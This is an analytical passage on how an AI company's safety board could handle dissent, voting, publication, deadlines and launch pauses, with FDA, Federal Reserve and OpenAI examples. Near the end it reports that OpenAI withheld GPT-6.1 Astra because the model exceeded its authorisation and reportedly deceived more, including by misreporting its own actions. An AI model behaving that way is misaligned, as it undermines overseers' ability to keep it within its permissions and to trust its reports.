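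Evidence from China suggests that dissenting can help a director's career, despite the risk that colleagues will see her as unreliable. Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, studied the individual votes of independent directors at Chinese listed companies from 2004 to 2012. They compared directors on the same board voting on the same proposal, which rules out the explanation that dissenters sit on worse boards. Directors with more of a career to protect, such as younger ones, were more likely to dissent. Dissent eventually brought directors more seats on other boards and a lower risk of punishment by regulators. Companies' governance also improved afterwards, mainly because shareholders, lenders and regulators reacted to the dissent.

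That mechanism depends on publication. If a dissent is recorded only in confidential minutes, lenders cannot react to it and other companies cannot hire the director because of it. It also depends on other companies wanting to hire her. China has thousands of listed companies, but there are only a handful of leading AI companies, and an expert whom one of them considers difficult may find the others cautious too. The independent directors who chose to dissent may also have been those who expected to benefit from it, so the study is weak evidence about what would happen to a member whose board's charter forced her to reveal her vote.

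### Voting in turn and voting together

Members can also lose their independence during the vote itself. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks panels of outside experts whether it should approve new drugs, and the panellists used to vote aloud one after another. Since 2007 they have voted simultaneously, usually by pressing a button, because the FDA worried that early votes influenced later ones. Each panellist then explains their vote on the record.

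Voting order could matter a great deal on the nine-member board. Suppose the members vote in turn without discussion, each would be right 70% of the time on her own evidence, and each votes for the answer with more evidence behind it, counting the votes she has heard. If the first two members approve, a third member with worrying evidence has two reassuring signs against one, so she approves as well. Every later member is in the same position and also approves. Economists call this an information cascade. If the first two disagree, their votes cancel out and the next two vote as if they were the first.

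| Votes needed to approve | Unsafe released, voting together | Unsafe released, voting in turn | Safe held back, voting together | Safe held back, voting in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.9% | 16% | 9.9% | 16% |
| 6 | 2.5% | 15% | 27% | 18% |
| 7 | 0.43% | 14% | 54% | 22% |
| 9 | 0.002% | 9% | 96% | 51% |

When members vote in turn, raising the threshold from five votes to seven hardly reduces unsafe releases, because the later votes add almost no information. The tally also becomes misleading, since the board would be unanimous 58% of the time, but its unanimous approvals would be right 84% of the time because they rest on the first two members' evidence.

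Real experts do not copy one another this mechanically, and they discuss the evidence before they vote. Newham and Midjord, in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (2019), fitted a statistical model to votes from the FDA's own panels and found that, under the old procedure, some panellists followed earlier votes instead of their own judgement. The FDA's worry was therefore justified, but the table shows the upper end of the problem's size.

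Simultaneous voting places no extra burden on a board, and a charter should require it for straw polls as well, since an open show of hands before the debate would let members influence each other's votes even earlier. The FDA's practice of asking members for their reasons immediately after the vote is also worth copying. Members cannot then change their votes to match the chair's explanation, and the minority's reasons go on record while they are fresh.

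### What publication does to the debate

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, provides the best test of what happens when a committee learns that the public will read its discussions. Staff had taped its meetings and kept transcripts, but most members did not know the transcripts survived. In 1993, under pressure from Congress, the committee agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Its votes were already public, so the change applied only to what members said.

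*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) compares the Federal Reserve's policy meetings before and after its 1993 decision to publish transcripts. After the decision, members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals on interest rates. But the chairman, Alan Greenspan, was also gaining authority in those years, which could by itself have discouraged his colleagues from disagreeing.

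Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, got around part of this problem by comparing new members with experienced ones. Publication should affect newcomers more because they have more of a reputation to make, whereas a more powerful chairman should affect everybody. The researchers used software to sort the transcripts by topic and found that newer members came better prepared, covering more subjects and citing more figures, but also conformed more and took less part in the back-and-forth. They then measured how far a member's words shaped what others said later, and concluded that the gain from better preparation was probably larger than the loss from conformity.

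This conclusion is more favourable to publication than Meade and Stasavage's, but influence over later speeches is an indirect measure of good decisions. An interest-rate committee also meets eight times a year to decide much the same question, so an objection that goes unheard at one meeting can be raised at the next. A safety board may have only one chance to hear an objection before a model's weights are public, so it loses more when a member withholds a doubt than when a member arrives unprepared.

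Members can also move the real debate out of the meeting. Swank and Visser (2013), in *Is Transparency to No Avail?*, modelled committees under pressure to open their meetings and showed how members respond by making deals in private beforehand. On a mixed board, the company appointees are the most likely to do this, since they work in the same building. If the board keeps full transcripts, the outside members could therefore end up making careful speeches after the appointees have already arranged the result.

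The harm in all these cases comes from publishing the discussion. Publishing only the tally and the final reasons avoids this, because members can still raise an idea, hear the response and drop it privately. The FDA's panels hold nearly everything in public, but they review products whose makers have already asked for permission to sell them, which is seldom true of an unreleased AI model.

### Secrecy before a launch

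A company has good reason to keep a dissent secret before a launch, because it could reveal an unannounced product to rivals or a weakness or dangerous ability to attackers. The commercial reason mostly ends at launch. The security reason may last for years, but it covers particular facts, such as which prompts defeat a safeguard, and very rarely the vote or the general objection.

The directors and the external auditor are already bound to confidentiality, so they should be able to read the full dissent before the launch, while it can still change the outcome. The dissenters should write a shorter public version for release on launch day, because company lawyers editing the text could cut the argument along with the details. The company could strike specific facts, and the auditor would settle any dispute over them.

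Employees who see the evidence first face a harder version of this problem, as a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed. A week after OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni from its safety and alignment work, they sent a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to three of the company's oversight bodies, including its Safety and Security Committee. They said they had followed the company's norms at the time, including in their contact with outside safety organisations, and warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors and to clarify how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

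OpenAI gave a different account. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, an internal investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and the company denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns. In the full statement, in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI refers to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" but does not describe it. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute from the two texts.

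Whichever account is right, an employee reading them would not know which documents she could safely show to whom. A charter can settle this by naming who may receive a safety objection with all its evidence, such as board members and the external auditor, and by promising that sending it to them will never count as a breach of confidentiality. The promise would not cover anything she sent to a journalist or a competitor.

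The date of publication also needs a rule, particularly when the board refuses a launch. The model then stays secret, so a rule tied to launch day would never take effect, and the members who wanted to release it would never have to defend their view. The Federal Reserve's five-year delay would be far too long when companies replace their leading models within months. A fixed limit of perhaps a year would let outsiders compare both sides' predictions with what happened while the same members were still on the board. The auditor could extend the limit only for facts that are still dangerous to publish.

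## Deciding in time for a launch

Waiting for a quorum, voting again after a deadlock and writing up a dissent all take time, and a company that has announced a launch date may treat any of these delays as a reason to bypass its board. A slow board can still be useful if it starts early enough, but how early it can start depends largely on which steps have to wait for the finished model.

### Where the time goes

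A board decision has five steps: members receive notice, get the evidence, deliberate, vote and write down their reasons. The table gives each step an invented length for the nine-member board and lists the rules that lengthen it.

| Step | Days | Rules that lengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 7 | Fixed notice periods, a high quorum, a composition quorum |
| Information | 14 | Equal access for outside members, a second set of tests |
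| Deliberation | 5 | A supermajority or unanimity, a duty to answer objections |
| Vote | 2 | Unanimous written consent, a second vote after a deadlock |
| Reasons | 7 | Published reasons, minority reports, review of the draft by the whole board |

The decision takes 35 days if the steps follow one another. If the company gives notice during testing and the board publishes its full reasons after the vote, the time from the first test results to the decision is only 21 days. The company could shorten this further by sending results as they arrive, but it might keep training the model while the board reads, so that the evidence describes an older version. A charter can require the company to tell the board of any later change and let a few members reopen the matter.

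A higher threshold adds time mainly when a vote fails. Suppose a split board sends the model back for 14 more days of testing before a second vote, and each member independently has a 70% chance of favouring the launch. Requiring six votes to either approve or refuse then adds an average of 3.4 days per launch, requiring seven adds 7.5 days, and requiring unanimity adds 13.4 days. Members also talk longer when they need more votes, as the jury experiments found.

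A high quorum delays decisions because the board must postpone any meeting that too few members attend. If the nine-member board can meet once a week and each member attends 80% of the time, a quorum of seven delays a decision by an average of two and a half days, a quorum of eight by nine days, and a quorum of nine by more than six weeks. These figures assume that attendance one week is unrelated to attendance the next, so they are too low for holiday periods such as August, when members may be away for several weeks.

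### The Oversight Board's deadlines

The Oversight Board's bylaws give it up to 90 days after a referral or an appeal to choose a case. The Board then aims to issue a decision within 90 days of publishing the selection. A standard case can therefore take about six months, and exceptional circumstances can extend the selection stage. The second period has to cover questions to Meta, advice from outside experts, the panel's deliberation, a written draft and the whole Board's review of it.

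Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the median lead on its capabilities index lasted about seven weeks. A 90-day review takes nearly twice that long. The comparison slightly exaggerates the difficulty because the index covers every developer and a safety board oversees only one, but a single company can release models at a similar pace. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and had planned to release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. A 90-day review starting on the first model's release date would have ended in December.

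The Oversight Board has an expedited route with a 30-day limit. Meta can request it when content could have urgent real-world consequences, and the co-chairs decide whether to accept. The co-chairs can also move a case they have already selected onto this route, but only with Meta's consent.

The Board saves some of the time because Meta has to send the relevant file with its request. It saves the rest by dropping safeguards. The Board may shorten the time for a statement from the person who posted the content, or do without one. The panel also decides without a vote of the full Board, so members outside the panel cannot send a weak decision to a new panel.

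Meta may also make interim decisions while it waits, though it agrees to be bound by the final ruling. This works well enough for a Facebook post, which Meta can later delete or restore, but a company that releases a model's weights cannot recall them. A safety board that copies the 30-day route would therefore have to bar the company from launching until the board rules.

### Standing panels and expedited review

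A standing panel saves time because its members can keep certain days free and already know how the tests work, but it also concentrates power. If the nine-member board drew three members at random for each launch, the three company appointees would hold a majority of the panel 23% of the time. On a random panel of five, they would do so 12% of the time. A permanent panel is not drawn at random, so whoever chooses its members may decide the outcome of every urgent case. Reserving two of three seats for outsiders solves that problem, but a panel of three makes more mistakes than a board of nine.

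US research ethics boards use a narrower shortcut. When a study involves no more than minimal risk and falls into a listed category, the chair or one or more experienced members can approve it without a meeting, but they must keep the other members informed of what they approve. They cannot reject a study. If they have doubts, it goes to the full board.

Suppose the nine-member board lets one, two or three reviewers approve a model for launch if they all think it is safe. Otherwise, the full board votes with a six-vote threshold. Each member is right 70% of the time, as before, and the reviewers keep their opinions in the full vote.

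| Reviewers | Safe models approved without a meeting | Unsafe models released in the end | Safe models held back in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2.5% | 27% |
| One | 70% | 31% | 13% |
| Two | 49% | 10% | 21% |
| Three | 34% | 4.5% | 25% |

With two reviewers, half of all safe models avoid a meeting, but the board releases as many unsafe ones as it would under a simple majority, so the charter's six-vote rule no longer has any effect. Three reviewers give a better trade-off, because a third of safe launches are approved quickly and unsafe releases nearly double from a low level.

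These rates assume that every launch may use the shortcut. Research ethics boards limit it to low-risk work, and that limit provides most of the protection. If only one eligible launch in a hundred were unsafe, two reviewers would approve about one unsafe release per thousand eligible launches. A company could reasonably accept that risk when adding a language or lowering a price. But someone has to decide which launches are eligible, and a company in a hurry will want to call its launch routine.

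### Votes without a meeting

Boards that vote in writing or electronically don't need to find an hour when everyone is free, and a travelling member can vote within minutes. A faction can abuse written consent, but email also causes a problem when nobody intends abuse.

If members send their votes to the whole group, late voters may follow early ones. A form that hides every vote until the deadline prevents this without delaying the decision.

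The lack of discussion is harder to fix. A charter could let any member turn an electronic vote into a video meeting, held within, say, two days. Most routine votes would probably go ahead without a meeting, and a member who had noticed an odd test result could show it to her colleagues before they voted. A member could also use this right to obstruct, but could delay each vote by only two days.

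### Deadlines, deemed approval and deemed refusal

If the board has not decided by a set date, the launch goes ahead under deemed approval and does not go ahead under deemed refusal. Both rules give the company a date to plan around, and the default outcome applies because the deadline has passed, not because a vote has failed.

From 1938 to 1962, American drug law used deemed approval, so a company could generally start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. When the manufacturer of thalidomide applied in 1960, the reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the application incomplete, and each new submission restarted the 60 days. The FDA had still not approved the drug when doctors in other countries linked it to severe birth defects. Congress then required the FDA to actively approve a drug before it could be sold.

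Kelsey could hold out because an incomplete file stopped the clock. Without that rule, a company gains from sending its evidence late, because each day of delay leaves the board less time to review it before approval becomes automatic. A safety board working under an automatic approval deadline therefore needs the power to declare the file incomplete, and its outside members should be able to use that power without the company appointees' votes.

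Deemed approval can also weaken a blocking minority. On the nine-member board with a six-vote rule, four opponents can defeat a motion to approve, but if the chair never calls the vote, the deadline passes and the model ships. The four therefore need the right to call a vote themselves. Under deemed refusal, the launch's supporters need that right, because a chair who opposes the launch can block it by leaving it off the agenda. Opponents can also avoid giving reasons by letting the deadline pass.

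A charter can set different consequences for the first and second missed deadlines. The first could extend the review by a week and require the chair to explain the delay to the company's directors. The second could count as a refusal, so the company would know the longest it might have to wait for a decision.

A deadline can influence decisions even when missing it has no automatic effect. Since 1992, the FDA has had target dates for reviewing drugs, in return for fees from manufacturers. It can reject an application, and if it misses the date, the drug does not go on sale by default. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that the FDA's approvals clustered in the two months before these dates. Drugs approved in that window later had more safety problems, including market withdrawals and new label warnings. In the first published results,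 their odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons were about five times those of other drugs, though the margin of error was wide enough that the true difference could have been close to zero.

FDA staff disputed the finding and the data behind it. The researchers corrected their dataset but continued to defend the link, and Carpenter reported it again with other co-authors in 2012. The correction makes the fivefold figure a poor guide to the size of any effect. The deadline also may not explain the link. Difficult applications take longer to review, so they are more likely to be undecided as the date approaches, and those drugs might have caused more problems whenever the FDA approved them.

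A deadline could still do harm, because the FDA evidence makes it plausible that reviewers who run out of time may settle a remaining doubt in favour of approval. An AI board can test itself for this by recording how many days before the launch date it made each decision and checking whether its late approvals led to more incidents. With a few launches a year, that would take a long time to show anything. A simpler protection is to move the launch date whenever members receive important results late, and the company can build a spare week into its schedule for this.

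### Temporary pauses

A temporary pause lets a few members delay a launch when the rest of the board is ready to proceed. On the nine-member board, a 14-day pause that any three members can trigger would delay safe launches by an average of 7.5 days, because members would trigger it for more than half of them.

The delay grows if the same three members can renew a pause every fortnight. A charter can prevent this by letting each member sign only one pause per model. If the three company appointees never sign, the six outsiders can trigger at most two pauses, or 28 days in total. The signatories should also have to name the test or document they are waiting for.

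A pause can end on a date or when someone judges that a condition has been met. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were partly of the second kind. In August, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that a significant number of research workloads related to Astra and to cybersecurity would stay paused until they met a tougher security standard. A condition suits a safety problem better than a date, since the fault may still be there when the date arrives. But OpenAI itself judged whether the condition was met. A board could combine the two by letting a pause expire after 14 days unless the external auditor confirms that the named test is still outstanding.

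### How OpenAI decides on a launch

OpenAI has built its launch process so that no committee can hold up a decision by failing to agree. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the roles:

- The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of leaders from across the company, reviews reports on a model's dangerous capabilities and on the safeguards against them. It can recommend deployment, ask for further evaluation, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose others.
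- OpenAI Leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, makes the final decision to launch and accepts any remaining risk.
- The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the board of directors, can review decisions and demand reports. The board may reverse a decision or order a different course.

The board therefore has the power to stop a release under this document. Under the terms on which Delaware's attorney general accepted OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release itself, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

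The SAG does not need a voting threshold, because its chair "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG". If eight of nine members opposed a launch and the chair supported it, the SAG could still recommend launching. Leadership appoints the chair and the members, who serve one-year terms. Leadership can also decide without the SAG, which has no ability to "filibuster" under the framework. These rules mean that the SAG cannot deadlock or lack a quorum and adds very little delay, but they do not protect a dissenting majority.

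The SAG's decision and reasoning are recorded, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information. The framework does not require the record to include objections from outvoted members. Adding them would take almost no time, because those members could attach a page to the recommendation that Leadership already has to read.

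OpenAI's framework also has a fast track, but only for urgent risks, not for models that are behind schedule. When a risk of severe harm develops quickly, the company can ask the SAG to process a report urgently, and the chair coordinates an immediate response with Leadership.

Some protection comes from fixed conditions instead of votes. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the "Critical" standard. This resembles deemed refusal, since work stops unless the company completes a defined task.

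Leadership can change those conditions as well as apply them, because the SAG reviews proposed changes to the framework and its recommendation then goes through the same process as a launch. The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI would have to announce the change, show that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. This is a more careful response to competition than abandoning the rule, though OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these requirements.

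OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet Californian and EU law. Material updates to it go to the SSC for oversight, and OpenAI must publish the changes with reasons within 30 days. For deployment decisions, the framework refers readers to the older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

Neither framework states a quorum, a voting threshold or a rule on dissent for the SAG or the SSC. The SSC is a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so its rules could be in the Foundation's bylaws. If the bylaws don't set different rules, Delaware's defaults would apply, and a committee of five could meet with three members and decide with two votes.

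When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May, its members were four directors, including Sam Altman, and five technical and policy staff, and it made recommendations to the full board. Altman, who decides on launches as chief executive, was therefore helping to oversee his own decisions. In September, OpenAI said the committee would become an independent oversight committee led by Zico Kolter (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024).

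Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined the committee in September 2026. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimated a 4% risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the next year and a 15% risk in the next three years, but warned that the numbers were subjective. A member with that view might well oppose a launch that colleagues support. OpenAI's two frameworks do not make clear whether the public, or even the full board, would learn of such a vote.

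### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

The release of GPT-6 Astra shows how little time a launch can leave for outside review:

- By 10 August 2026, OpenAI had announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra. It had paused work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, and it planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate Astra before deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).
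- On 18 August, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The 2025 version had stated that OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level.
- On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified the model as Critical for cybersecurity.
- On 3 September, a phased release began, initially limited to businesses, as Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported.

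If the nine-member board had begun its 35-day decision process on 10 August, it would have finished on 14 September, eleven days after the release started. The 21-day version would have finished on 31 August, provided the company sent its test results throughout. A review that waited for the formal classification would have had two days before the release.

*Path to Astra* presents the classification as the company's own view ("We now believe"). Under the framework, Leadership would have decided to deploy after a recommendation from the SAG. OpenAI does not appear to have published any vote by the SAG, the SSC or the board on GPT-6 Astra, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone objected.

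OpenAI was more open about its reasons for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September, Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it told users about its work. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that she also described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and stopping it from giving up when a task gets difficult. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026), the Wall Street Journal had reported that the model deceived more than its predecessor, including by misreporting its own actions.

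None of these accounts names the person or body that made the decision or mentions a vote. Beaumont's Associated Press report, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, attributes the concerns to OpenAI's researchers. The reason Jain gave only partly fits the SAG's remit. Under the Preparedness Framework, the SAG assesses severe harm in three areas of capability. Exceeding instructions is not one of them, although such behaviour can weaken the safeguards in all three. The *Frontier Governance Framework* does cover deception and loss of control. The decision may have come through the ordinary process, or safety staff and management may have made it outside that process.

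The reports differ on whether OpenAI scrapped the release (Cyprus Mail) or delayed it (Beaumont). The difference matters to a board because a refusal stands until the company makes a new request, whereas a delay needs a date or a condition. A recorded motion would have shown which one OpenAI chose.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for its "seemingly unilateral" decision to withhold the model but argued that a private company should not be responsible for making it. OpenAI decided quickly because it needed nobody else's agreement, and it could reverse the decision just as quickly for the same reason. A binding vote by a safety board would slow both decisions, so it would delay a careful company in withholding a model as well as a careless one in releasing it.

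OpenAI described its approach again on 18 November 2026, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model needs a safety review before it advances to each stage, from research to internal use to public release. The SAG may review the resulting determinations, and the SSC oversees them. OpenAI accepts that this will slow some releases. Reviewing a model at every stage spreads the work over months and would give a board's outside members time to learn about the model before anyone sets a launch date.
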